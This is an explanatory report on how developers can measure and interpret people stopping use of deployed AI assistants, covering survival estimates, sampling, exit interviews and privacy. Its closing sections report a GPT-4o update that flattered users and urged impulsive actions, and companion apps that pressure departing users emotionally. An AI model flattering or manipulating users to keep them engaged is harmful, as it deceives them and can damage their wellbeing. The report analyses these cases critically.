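Agreement may be even lower for general chatbots. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about a large study of ChatGPT, reports that human raters reached a kappa of only 0.13 when judging how well 149 conversations had gone.

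A developer could therefore train a classifier that closely matches its annotators' labels but misjudges whether users were satisfied. Users' own ratings are better labels but harder to collect without changing how people behave. For *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), 115 people rated 8,060 replies from AI assistants, and 1,261 of the ratings were neutral or dissatisfied. But the participants had to meet each task's requirements, so someone who would normally have given up after two bad replies had a reason to continue.

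### What each kind of mistake costs

A developer that mistakes a satisfied exit for a dissatisfied one may look for a fault that doesn't exist, bother a satisfied user, or redesign the assistant to keep people talking after they have what they need. If it makes the opposite mistake, the problem goes unnoticed and the reported success rate goes up. Castellanos, Daw and colleagues (2024) describe a similar trade-off for contact centres, where closing a quiet chat too late wastes capacity and closing it too early may anger a customer who is still there.

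The balance between the two mistakes depends on how common dissatisfaction is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users who leave are dissatisfied, and the classifier has the same error rates as the one for phone searches. It would flag 222 of the 300 dissatisfied users and 154 of the 700 satisfied ones. If a developer contacted everyone flagged, 41% of the people contacted would be satisfied, and the developer would miss 78 dissatisfied users. If only 100 of the 1,000 were dissatisfied, 73% of the people contacted would be satisfied.

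The developer can shift this balance by changing the predicted probability of dissatisfaction at which the classifier flags someone. Castellanos and colleagues gave both mistakes equal weight and arrived at a cut-off of 0.47. If missing a dissatisfied user is four times as bad as checking on a satisfied one, the developer should flag anyone with more than a 20% chance of being dissatisfied. At exactly 20%, the expected loss is the same whether the developer ignores the person (0.2 × 4 = 0.8) or checks on them (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). The 20% cut-off is right only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

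### From leaving a session to leaving a product

People can stop using a product because they got what they wanted, just as they can end a session for that reason. Outside judges would probably also have trouble telling whether people who stopped using a product were satisfied. If annotators misjudge satisfaction when they can read the whole conversation, they are unlikely to do better with only a list of login dates.

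The proportions found for search don't apply to other products, because a weather search meets a need that lasts a few seconds, while much office work recurs. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of abandoned American phone searches were good abandonments, in which the user left satisfied, but that is no reason to think the same share of idle office licences belong to satisfied users. The share could be higher for an exam-revision app, which students stop needing after the exam.

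Satisfied searchers tend to come back with another question, so you can eventually get some indication from the log of whether a session went well. That evidence is missing for people who have abandoned a product, since by definition they don't come back.

It is also harder to tell when someone has left a product. *Some Customers Would Rather Leave Without Saying Goodbye* (Ascarza, Netzer and Hardie, 2018) studies companies that lose some customers who formally cancel and others who ignore everything the company sends. The company knows when a customer cancels and can ask for the reason right away, but if someone leaves silently, the developer may not notice for weeks. By then the person may not remember which bad answer put them off.

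People seem somewhat more likely to leave after bad sessions, though the evidence is mixed. In the student ChatGPT study, frustration preceded weeks of lower use. For the Google coding assistant, *Reading Between the Lines* compared the mood of each developer's messages over four weeks with whether they used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so mood accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who came back. The classifier that labeled mood matched human labels only 75% of the time, which probably weakened the correlation. Developers may also have kept using an assistant that annoyed them because it was quicker than working without it.

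## How to measure non-use in a deployed AI system

Login dates rarely show why someone stopped using a system, and it is hard to work out afterwards who could have used it, on which days and for what. A developer who wants to measure non-use therefore has to decide what to record before people start using the system.

### Who could have used it, and when

Measuring non-use starts with a list of everyone who has access, including when each person's access began and ended. Suppose an employer buys 500 licences, 300 people try the assistant and 180 of them still use it two months later. That is 60% of the people who tried it, but only 36% of the people with access. The 60% figure is a better guide to what people thought of the assistant, while the 36% figure is a better guide to how many licences the employer is paying for that go unused.

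It can be unclear who belongs on the list, for example when some licence holders are contractors or on long leave. Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis in their study of Microsoft's coding agent with two other versions of their sample, and the results had the same direction and order of magnitude.

The developer also has to define use. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured how much engineers used GitHub Copilot in their editors, they counted only days when an engineer accepted a suggestion or sent a message. Copilot offers suggestions while people type, so a looser rule could have counted anyone who had it switched on. An assistant that automatically summarises every meeting needs a similar rule, such as counting only the summaries that someone opens.

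The next decision is what counts as an occasion, a time when the person could have used the system for a task it is meant for. Suppose 100 lawyers have an assistant that reviews contracts, and 40 of them don't open it in March. If 25 of the 40 had no contracts to review, then 75 lawyers had an occasion and 15 of them didn't use the assistant, so the non-use rate is 20% rather than 40%.

Counting occasions separately for each type of task also shows when someone avoids the assistant for only some of their work. A lawyer who uses it for nine of ten supplier contracts and none of ten employment contracts has used it on 45% of occasions. That looks like moderate use until the developer separates the two kinds of contract.

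Some employers already keep records of the occasions when an AI system could have been used, such as a hospital's visit notes or a software team's pull requests. There is no such record for a general office assistant. The developer could count documents written or meetings held, but an assistant would not have helped with many of these, so the result would overstate non-use. It would still be useful for comparing one month with the next.

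### When silence counts as stopping

A developer can choose an abandonment threshold by looking at how often people returned after gaps of different lengths. The figures below are invented.

| Days without use | People who reached that point | Came back later | Share who came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 500 | 158 | 32% |
| 30 | 400 | 58 | 15% |
| 60 | 360 | 18 | 5% |

With a 14-day threshold, almost a third of the people the developer counted as having left would come back. A 60-day threshold would reduce that to one in twenty, but the developer would not notice a departure for two months. A sensible compromise is to contact people after 14 days and report them as having left only after 60.

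If people need the system at different rates, it may be better to count missed occasions than days without use. Someone who normally uses an assistant on 80% of occasions has a 4% chance of skipping any two in a row (0.2 × 0.2). Someone who uses it on 30% of occasions skips two in a row about half the time, and the chance falls to 4% only at nine in a row. The developer could therefore contact the first person after two missed occasions and the second after nine. This calculation assumes that each occasion is independent of the last, but one busy fortnight can cause a run of misses. Even a satisfied user will probably have a few such runs in a year.

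Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the developer should check whether the conclusions change with a shorter or longer one, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues did with their rule of five days' use in the first 14. They also left out engineers who first used the agent in the last 14 days of the study, because those engineers had not yet had the full 14 days. Similarly, a developer with a 60-day threshold can't yet classify someone who last used the system three weeks ago. Once the person crosses the threshold, the developer should date the departure to the last use, since that is closest to whatever made them stop.

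### Groups by start date, task and version

The developer should group users by when they started and track each group separately. Suppose 400 people start in January, 600 in February and 900 in March, and that 60%, 50% and 40% of them are still using the system a month later. The number who stay for a month rises from 240 to 300 to 360, even though the share of new users who stay falls by a third.

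The fall doesn't necessarily mean the system has got worse, because the keenest people tend to start first. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest this is one reason an earlier study found that productivity gains from Cursor, an AI code editor, faded within months. That study averaged over whole projects, and its averages may have included more lukewarm users as the tool spread.

A change in who is using the system can also make a better version look worse. In this invented example, the new version keeps more accountants and more lawyers than the old one:

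| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants who stay | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Lawyers who stay | 10 of 20 (50%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| Everyone who stays | 82 of 100 (82%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |

The overall figure drops from 82% to 63% because most of the new version's users are lawyers, and the assistant suits lawyers less well. A developer who compared only the overall figures might withdraw the new version even though it is an improvement.

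But the more groups a developer compares, the more likely one is to stand out by chance. If 20 groups have the same true abandonment rate and the developer tests each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look unusual. Murphy-Hill and colleagues faced this problem when they compared how much engineers at eight career levels and in five tenure bands gained from the agents. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false alarms among the groups it flags. The procedure ranks the groups by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if chance alone were at work. With 20 groups and a 5% limit, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. The developer then investigates the last group that passes and every group ranked above it, including any that missed their own thresholds.

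### Licence changes, outages and rival tools

Some gaps in a log don't result from a user's decision. The developer can account for them only by recording their dates when they happen.

| Event | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| The system goes down | Leave out occasions during the outage |
| The person is on leave or has reached a spending limit | Leave out occasions until they can use it again |
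| The employer withdraws the licence, or the person changes jobs | Stop following the person on that date, without counting them as having left |
| The person gets access to a rival tool | Keep following them, and note the date |

Non-use is hardest to record when people turn to another tool instead. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, experts say that staff with an approved AI tool may still use personal accounts for some queries. Their employers often don't know who is using which tools, particularly on personal devices. A developer can record when an employer buys a competing product, but it will have to ask people about their personal accounts.

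Licence withdrawals can also hide abandonment. Many employers take back unused licences to save money. If an employer reclaims every licence after 30 idle days and the developer counts abandonment only after 60, the developer will record hardly any abandonment, because people lose their licences first. So the developer needs to know why the employer withdrew each licence, and should count people who lost theirs through lack of use as having abandoned the system.

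### Estimating how many people stay

Even with good records, the developer has to decide how to count people who lost their licences for unrelated reasons. The standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Medical researchers often use it to estimate how many patients survive for a given time after treatment when some patients have lost touch with the researchers.

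For each week, the developer calculates the share of people it could still observe who kept using the system, then multiplies the weekly shares together. If n people are using the system at the start of a week and d of them stop, the share for that week is 1 − d/n. Someone who loses a licence counts in n while they have it and then drops out of the calculation.

Suppose 200 people start using an assistant. During the first week 30 stop, and at the end of the week another 20 lose their licences because their department's budget has run out.

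| Week | Using it at the start | Stopped | Lost licence | Share who stayed that week | Estimated share still using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 30 | 20 | 170 ÷ 200 = 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 150 | 30 | 0 | 120 ÷ 150 = 0.80 | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 |
| 3 | 120 | 12 | 0 | 108 ÷ 120 = 0.90 | 0.68 × 0.90 = 0.612 |

The developer estimates that 61% of people would still be using the assistant after three weeks if nobody had lost a licence. Counting the 20 people who lost licences as having abandoned it would give 108 ÷ 200, or 54%. Leaving them out entirely would give 108 ÷ 180, or 60%, which is still slightly too low because it ignores that all 20 kept using the assistant through the first week.

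The method in effect assumes that the 20 would have behaved like the 150 who kept their licences. Of those 150, 108 (72%) were still using the assistant after the third week. If 72% of the 20 had also stayed, that would add 14.4 people, and (108 + 14.4) ÷ 200 is again 0.612.

The assumption fails if the employer took licences from the people who seemed least interested, but the developer can check how much the estimate depends on it. The true figure is 54% if all 20 would have stopped and 64% if all of them would have stayed. This range is narrow because only a tenth of the group lost their licences. It would have been much wider if the employer had withdrawn 100 licences.

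The estimate also has sampling error if the developer wants to apply it to future users as well as these 200. The usual formula (Greenwood's) gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 68%, so a second version of the assistant that kept 65% of people after three weeks would not clearly be better than the first.

### Asking people who did not answer

A survival estimate shows how many people stopped using the system but not what they thought of it. The developer could survey everyone, but it is hard to predict which way the answers will lean. Experts consulted by Rao and colleagues said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only if they are unhappy, but in the Swiss hospital surveys the most satisfied patients were the most likely to reply. Both patterns could occur with AI systems, since a pop-up reaches only people who still have the program open and may irritate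 them.

Two-phase sampling avoids having to guess. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed it in 1946 for surveys that went out by post. *Method of estimation in the presence of non-response and measurement errors simultaneously* (2014) describes their plan, in which researchers first post the questionnaire to everyone and then send interviewers to a sample of the people who didn't reply. The estimated average is

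w₁ȳ₁ + w₂ȳ₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of people who did and didn't answer at first, ȳ₁ is the average of the first answers and ȳ₂ is the average from the follow-up interviews.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people with access to an assistant, 280 answered the survey and 200 of those (71%) were satisfied. Suppose the developer picks 72 of the other 720 at random, phones them and finds that 36 are satisfied. Each of the 72 represents ten people, so about 360 of the 720 are satisfied. The corrected estimate is (200 + 360) ÷ 1,000, or 56%, which matches the true figure in that example.

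The exact match is partly luck. With 72 interviews, the estimate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and reducing that to five would take about 156 interviews. The developer can use the log to narrow the margin without doing more interviews. In the example, half of the 720 still use the assistant and half have stopped. If the developer interviews 36 people from each half, the margin falls to about six points, because the two halves differ a lot in satisfaction and the sample can no longer include too many people from one half by chance.

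Some of the 72 will probably refuse to talk. Suppose 48 talk, and 24 of those are satisfied. Overall satisfaction is then 44% if none of the 24 who refuse are satisfied, and 68% if they all are. That range is wide, but the original survey alone could only place satisfaction between 20% and 92%. Persuading most of a small sample to talk is therefore more useful than sending another reminder to all 720.

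Large surveys use the same approach. It lets researchers concentrate their effort on a few of the people who didn't respond, with more intensive and sometimes more tailored follow-up (Smith 2006, *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*). The American Community Survey contacts people by post, telephones those who haven't replied after a month, and a month after that visits a third of those it still hasn't heard from (IPUMS USA, *Sample Design and Estimation in the American Community Survey*). A developer can similarly start with a form inside the assistant, follow it with an email, and then telephone a random sample of those who answered neither.

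People may answer differently depending on who interviews them. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review published by Statistics Canada, differences between interviewers can become the largest source of error when there are few of them. To remove this effect, the US Census introduced forms in 1960 that people filled in themselves. If one enthusiastic member of the developer's staff makes all 72 calls, people may be too polite to complain, and the data would not reveal it. Assigning the calls at random among three or four callers would at least show whether their results differ.

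### A short exit interview

An interview with someone who has stopped using the system should establish whether they stopped because it did not suit their needs or for another reason, such as no longer needing it or a rule against using it. Asking about this takes a few minutes.

| Question | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| What were you doing the last time you used it, and how did it go? | Faults and poor results |
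| Do you still have to do that task, or will you again? | A need that has ended, or one that comes and goes |
| How do you do it now? | A rival tool, a colleague who does it for them, or a return to the old method |
| Could you use the system tomorrow if you wanted to? | A lost licence, a rule, the cost or an unsuitable device |
| Did anyone show you how to use it for that task? | Lack of training |
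| Did you have time to learn it? | Other demands on their time |
| Do you object to using AI for this? | Refusal on principle |
| If we could change one thing, what would it be, and would you then come back? | Which reason was decisive |

The open question comes first so that the later ones don't suggest reasons to people before they give their own. The last question helps identify which reason mattered, since people often have several. Someone may say that an assistant is slow, that they never had any training and that they dislike AI, but if they would have kept using a faster assistant, speed was the deciding reason.

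Misfit is clear when a tax adviser files returns every month, has a working licence for the assistant and some training, but went back to doing the returns by hand because the assistant kept getting thresholds wrong. A recruiter who has filled every vacancy and expects to start hiring again in spring has stopped because there is no current need, which is not misfit. Petrie and colleagues point out that needs can change permanently, temporarily or from day to day, as when someone with dyslexia has more trouble with spelling when tired. The second question therefore covers future needs as well as present ones.

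Petrie and colleagues also distinguish a poor fit with the person from a poor fit with the task. A hearing aid can restore someone's hearing but be too uncomfortable to wear all day, and an assistant can draft good letters but be useless to someone who can't read its small type. Petrie and colleagues add that people often abandon devices whose settings are hard to change, so it is worth checking whether a setting would have solved the problem. If so, making the setting easier to find may be enough.

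The developer should ask some current users the same questions. If 60% of those who left mention wrong answers, but so do 50% of those who stayed, wrong answers do little to explain why people leave, even if they are the most common complaint. If 15% of those who left and 3% of those who stayed say the assistant doesn't work with their screen reader, that is much better evidence of a reason for leaving, even though fewer people mention it.

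Murphy-Hill and colleagues had excellent records of who stopped using Microsoft's coding agent but no interviews of this kind. They had 609 survey responses, but these came from people who had attended an internal event of demonstrations and training sessions on agents, and the questions were about how their work had changed. The responses helped explain why engineers took up the agent, but the researchers couldn't use them to test their idea that some engineers left because they had a familiar tool to fall back on.

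Once the developer has some reasons, it can combine them with the survival estimate. In the example of 200 people, 39% had stopped by the end of the third week. Suppose the interviews suggest that a third of those who stopped each week no longer needed the assistant. The developer can work out the share of the whole group who left for that reason by multiplying, for each week, the share who were still using it when the week began by the share who then left because their need had ended:

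1. In the first week, 1 × 10 ÷ 200 = 0.050.
2. In the second week, 0.85 × 10 ÷ 150 = 0.057.
3. In the third week, 0.68 × 4 ÷ 120 = 0.023.

The total is 13%, which leaves 26% who stopped for other reasons, including misfit. The abandonment rate the developer should worry about is therefore at most 26%, and probably less after excluding people who found a cheaper tool or were never trained.

### What monitoring rules ask for

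Neither European law nor American guidance on monitoring AI systems requires developers to measure non-use. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Under the current text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. The article doesn't mention non-use.

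A provider could argue that non-use is still relevant. Under the Act's definition of post-market monitoring, given in *Chapter IX* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, providers review "experience gained from the use" of their systems to see whether they need to correct anything. People who tried a system and gave up have such experience, though people who never tried it don't. But a provider could probably comply with Article 72 without counting the people who stopped, because a system can be accurate, secure and well documented and still be a nuisance to use.

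The detailed requirements may become clearer in 2027. The Act originally required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. An amendment in July 2026 instead gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template. That is three months before most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Many of the systems discussed here, including general office assistants, would not usually count as high-risk.

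Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, drawing on three NIST workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers. Non-use would fit under human factors, the category that covers how people interact with a system, but they don't discuss it. They also exclude "measuring adoption" from their scope, by which they seem to mean the spread of AI across the economy rather than the number of people who stop using one product.

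Workshop participants described several problems that would make non-use easy to overlook. They said that developers should think harder about what they can learn from usage data, and that tracking a system over a long period is difficult. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easiest to get. For a developer, the easiest data to get are errors and complaints.

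NIST (2025) describes a testing programme in which annotators label whether an AI application's output met the user's requirements and how the conversation ended. The programme looks at how people leave a conversation, not whether they stop using the product. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a draft method for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. The announcement doesn't mention non-use, but organisations using the method can choose what to measure, so they could include it.

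### Protecting people who stay away

If monitoring identifies the people who don't use an AI system, their employer might punish them. Punishment is unfair to people whom the system doesn't suit, and it leads employees to fill the log with pointless queries, as happened at the Chinese medical-device company.

Replacing names with code numbers gives little protection. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's activity can help identify its user even when the identifier itself reveals nothing. For example, a manager who knows who was working late on Sunday can pick out that person's record. The records that Murphy-Hill and colleagues used were even more sensitive, because they linked each engineer's use of AI tools to personnel data such as career stage, length of service and manager.

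Staff would be safer if the developer, or a research team they don't report to, kept the individual records and gave the employer only figures for groups above a minimum size, such as ten people, though the minimum is not enough by itself.

- If all 12 members of a team are non-users, the figure for the team identifies every one of them. The report should therefore give a vaguer figure, such as "more than 80%", when nearly everyone in a group is a non-user.
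- Two reports can reveal what neither reveals alone. Suppose a team has 11 members and five non-users in March, and ten members and four non-users in April. If Anna is the only person who left the team, her manager can guess that she wasn't using the assistant.

A minimum group size also limits how finely the developer can split the results. An employer with 600 staff, six departments, five kinds of task and four versions of the system has 120 combinations averaging five people each, so hardly any would be large enough to report. Splitting by department and task alone gives 30 groups of about 20. Survival estimates have the same problem in later weeks, when only a few people remain and each departure causes a visible drop in the curve. The developer can end the published curve once fewer than ten people are left.

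Rao and colleagues note that other researchers call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity. The British trade department, which had only group figures, was at the privacy end. The developer can avoid much of the trade-off by calculating from individual records and publishing only the results.

Exit interviews are harder to keep private because somebody has to contact the people who stopped using the system. If the developer invites only those people, a colleague who sees an invitation learns that its recipient has stopped. Inviting some current users at the same time hides this, and the developer needs to interview them anyway for comparison.

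## How a developer can respond to non-use

Exit interviews leave the developer with a list of reasons, and many of them call for something other than a better product.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The system does the task badly | People still do the task and have access, but went back to their old method and describe similar faults | Change how the system behaves on that task, then test the change |
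| The system suits the task but not this person or workplace | Non-use clusters in certain jobs, devices or employers, while others keep using the system for the same task | Change settings, or match people with a different tool |
| Nobody showed them how to use it, or they had no time to learn | People can't say what the system could do for them, or meant to try it and never did | Train them on a task of their own, in working hours |
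| A rule, a cost or a lost licence stops them | Access records show a gap, or people say they would use it tomorrow if they could | Restore access, clarify the rule or change the price |
| A rival tool does the job | The task continues elsewhere | Ask why they prefer the rival, and compete only if it does the work better |
| The need has ended | The person has had no occasion to use the system since stopping | Accept it, and make it easy to come back |
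| The person refuses on principle | They object to AI itself, whatever its quality | Respect the refusal and keep another way of doing the job |
| The system suits few of the people it is for | Several tested fixes have failed, or the system does harm | Withdraw it |

The wrong response to non-use can do damage. For example, if staff stop using an assistant because nobody trained them, and the developer redesigns it, the people who had learned to use it have to relearn it.

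Better technology could not have brought back everyone in Zhou and colleagues' survey of autistic adults who had given up an assistive technology. Of the 99 who gave a clear reason, 57 described problems with the technology and 42 described personal growth or wanting to be independent of it. Some of the 42 may have wanted independence partly because the technology was a nuisance, but a developer who sent them all an improved version would misunderstand why many of them had stopped using it.

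Developers can easily mistake refusal for ignorance. *Minor Resistance* discusses the pitfalls of two frameworks that dominate human-computer interaction research on assistive technology. One explains adoption by how useful and easy to use people think a technology is, and the other by how well it suits them. A developer who relies on either may treat a refusal as a problem to solve by demonstrating the tool again or offering a different one. Neither step would change the mind of someone who objects to AI's environmental impact.

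When someone objects to using a system, the developer can ask once whether they would use it under different conditions. Someone who worries about confidential data, for example, might accept a system that runs on the employer's own servers. After that, the developer should record the answer and stop sending reminders, since pressure tends to make people use the system just for show.

### Matching people with tools

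Marcia Scherer's Matching Person and Technology approach is meant to prevent non-use when someone is choosing a device. According to *Psychosocial Consequences of Spinal Cord Injury*, it takes into account the setting in which the person will use the device, the person's temperament, and the device's characteristics.

Professionals apply it with a questionnaire, which Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Assistive Technology Device Predisposition Assessment* describes in detail. The first form has 54 questions about the person's abilities, quality of life, and characteristics such as mood, self-esteem and family support. The second has 12 questions about how much they expect to benefit from a particular device. After using the device for a while, the person fills in a follow-up version about how much they benefited and why they stopped using it, if they did. The process takes half an hour to an hour,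 sometimes longer.

Comparing the two device scores could reveal a poor fit before a user abandons the system. Suppose an accountant scores an assistant at 50 before using it and 28 three months later. She may still open it every day because her manager expects it, but the questions on which her score fell would show where it had fallen short for her.

The evidence that the questionnaire reduces abandonment is weak. In a 2005 study summarised by Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, trained vocational counsellors in 25 American states assessed 159 people, including some of their friends. Three to four months later, people rated how well their device matched their needs, averaging 6.2 out of 10 in one group and 8.1 in the other. The summary describes this as preliminary evidence that the questionnaire can predict a good match. But average ratings can't show whether people with better initial scores got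 better matches, and the summary mentions no comparison group assessed without the questionnaire. Scherer was one of the two people who last updated the summary.

The SCIRE Project's *Research Summary* (2022) describes a follow-up questionnaire for 39 people with spinal cord injuries who had received devices through a foundation. Only 18 replied. Users and non-users differed on whether the device fitted their usual routine and whether they felt secure using it. If the researchers tested all 12 device questions, chance alone would produce two or more such differences about one time in eight. Jiménez Arberas and colleagues used the same questionnaire in Spain and found no significant differences between users and non-users.

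The follow-up is more useful as a warning against treating all non-use as failure. People had replaced or no longer needed 13 devices, and had discarded only three. These counts are unreliable because the categories add up to 49 devices, but the summary gives a total of 44.

*An interdisciplinary approach to evaluating the need for assistive technology* (Verza, Carvalho and colleagues, 2006) gives better evidence that careful selection matters. Until the end of 1999, a doctor at an Italian rehabilitation centre prescribed equipment for people with multiple sclerosis on a physical therapist's recommendation. In 2000, an occupational therapist and a psychologist joined them, and the team began following a standard protocol. Patients abandoned 37.3% of the 67 devices they got before the change and 9.5% of the 84 they got afterwards.

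That is a large fall, and the team did not achieve it by handing out fewer devices. But the protocol was not Scherer's questionnaire, and devices may have improved between the two periods. People had also owned the later devices for less time, although this probably explains only part of the fall. In both periods, people gave up most of the abandoned devices immediately or within the first year.

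A developer without time to look closely at every licence could ask people which task they want help with, how often they do it and where, then give licences first to those whose answers fit what the system does well. Abandonment would then fall even if the system stayed the same, so the developer should not treat the drop as evidence that the product has improved.

### Testing a fix

The Italian centre compared different years, so anything else that changed between them could have affected the result. To avoid this, a developer can assign users at random to the fixed system or the old one and compare how many abandon each.

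The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the abandonment rates without and with the fix. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, the risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80%.

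Suppose 40% of people currently abandon an assistant and the developer hopes to reduce this to 34%.

1. (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84.
2. 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.4644.
3. (0.40 − 0.34)² = 0.0036.
4. 7.84 × 0.4644 ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 1,010 people per group.

Detecting a fall to 37% would take about 4,120 people per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A pilot with 300 licences, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect only a fall to about 25%.

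The developer can often test a fix on fewer people by including only the users it is meant for. Suppose 40% of users review contracts, and 60% of them stop using the system, compared with about 27% of other users, for an overall rate of 40%. A fix that cuts the rate among contract reviewers to 45% would lower the overall rate to 34%. Testing it on all users would require the 1,010 people per group calculated above, but testing it only on contract reviewers would require about 170 per group.

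Colleagues influence one another, so the developer may need to assign whole teams rather than individuals. The sample then has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the share of the variation in abandonment that lies between teams. With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.45 and each group needs about 1,470 people. Assigning whole firms would require a much larger sample. If a quarter of the variation lay between firms, as it did for Copilot use in the trial at 66 companies, and each firm had 100 users, the developer would need about 260 firms per group.

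When a developer tests a fix, the result should count everyone assigned to it, including those who ignored it. If only the people who finish a new tutorial keep using the system, counting just them would credit the tutorial with enthusiasm they already had. *Hearing Aid Service Models, Technology, and Patient Outcomes*, a randomised trial, reports how many hours people wore their hearing aids, both for everyone assigned to each group and for those who followed the plan, and the two analyses led to the same conclusion. People served by an audiologist wore their hearing aids longer and were more satisfied than people in two over-the-counter groups. High-end devices did no better than low-end ones on any measure.

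A developer could similarly test user training and a stronger model in the same trial, rather than assume that the stronger model is the answer. The hearing aid result may not carry over, because today's AI models differ from one another much more than the two grades of hearing aid did.

### Making retention the goal

The main danger in monitoring non-use is that the developer stops asking why people leave and only tries to keep them. A trial that measures only abandonment can make a change look successful when it keeps people using a system without helping them.

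On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of honesty). In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

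In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might not have prevented the mistake. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, according to four employees, people in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version daily. The higher return rate therefore counted in favour of a version that OpenAI withdrew within days.

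According to the article, OpenAI compared finished versions of the model by whether people came back. The article doesn't say that the company trained the model to make people return, but choosing between versions this way can have a similar effect. If a developer makes five versions and releases the one that brings the most people back, it selects for whatever makes people return, including flattery.

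Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some had been using ChatGPT for many hours every day. These cases don't establish how often this happens or how far ChatGPT was to blame, but a developer who looked only for abandonment would have had no reason to worry about these users.

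*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by De Freitas and colleagues, shows how a system can delay people who are trying to leave. The researchers had an AI model chat with six companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps together answered 374 of 1,000 farewells with emotional pressure, such as telling the user they were leaving too soon, suggesting that the companion would suffer, or hinting at something the user would miss. The sixth app, which focuses on wellness, never did.

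In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. Those who got a neutral reply stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed another 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The researchers found no sign that enjoyment explained the extra time. Curiosity explained it for the "before you go" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages sent after the manipulative replies.

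The researchers then showed 1,137 other people one of these exchanges in an imaginary app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye and 74 after "No, you're not going". The "one more thing" reply had kept people longest, and its average was 43, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. If people behave as they said they would, a developer could use this tactic without seeing any rise in abandonment. However, they were responding to a single message, and people might tire of the tactic after a month.

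### Is coming back a fair measure of value?

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also said it tracks how often people come back, from every day to once a month, and takes repeat visits as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

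There is a good argument for judging an assistant by whether people return to it. Most people who use ChatGPT are free to stop and have other assistants to choose from, so those who keep coming back probably get something from it. In the earlier table of invented stopping rates, only 15% of the people still using a tool with many substitutes were poorly served by it. An assistant is also less likely to get return visits by accident than long sessions, since a session may be long only because the assistant needed six attempts to give a usable answer.

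However, people also return to things they would be better off using less. MIT Media Lab, which studied ChatGPT use with OpenAI, reports that longer daily use was associated with worse outcomes and that people who saw the AI as a friend were more likely to experience negative effects. These are correlations, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Either way, a developer who measures success by how often people return would count the heaviest users as the most successful cases.

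The two sides may be thinking of different uses. A lawyer who returns to an assistant because another contract has arrived has a need that comes from outside the product, whereas a companion app that ends a conversation on a cliffhanger creates the need that brings the person back. A developer can look for the difference by checking whether use rises and falls with the user's workload, and by asking people whether they wish they used the system less. Neither check is conclusive for a companion app, because there is no outside record of when someone needed company.

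OpenAI still had an incentive to increase use after its statement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A developer can keep the benefits of monitoring non-use by treating it as a reason to investigate and never as a training reward. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers that score well. If the score is whether the user returns, a useful answer and a cliffhanger can earn the same reward. Training on return might also teach a chatbot to apologise more, since apologies came before weeks of heavier use in the student ChatGPT histories. If the developer uses non-use only to choose whom to phone, training does not reward the model for keeping people, and the interviews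 can show that many of those who left were satisfied.

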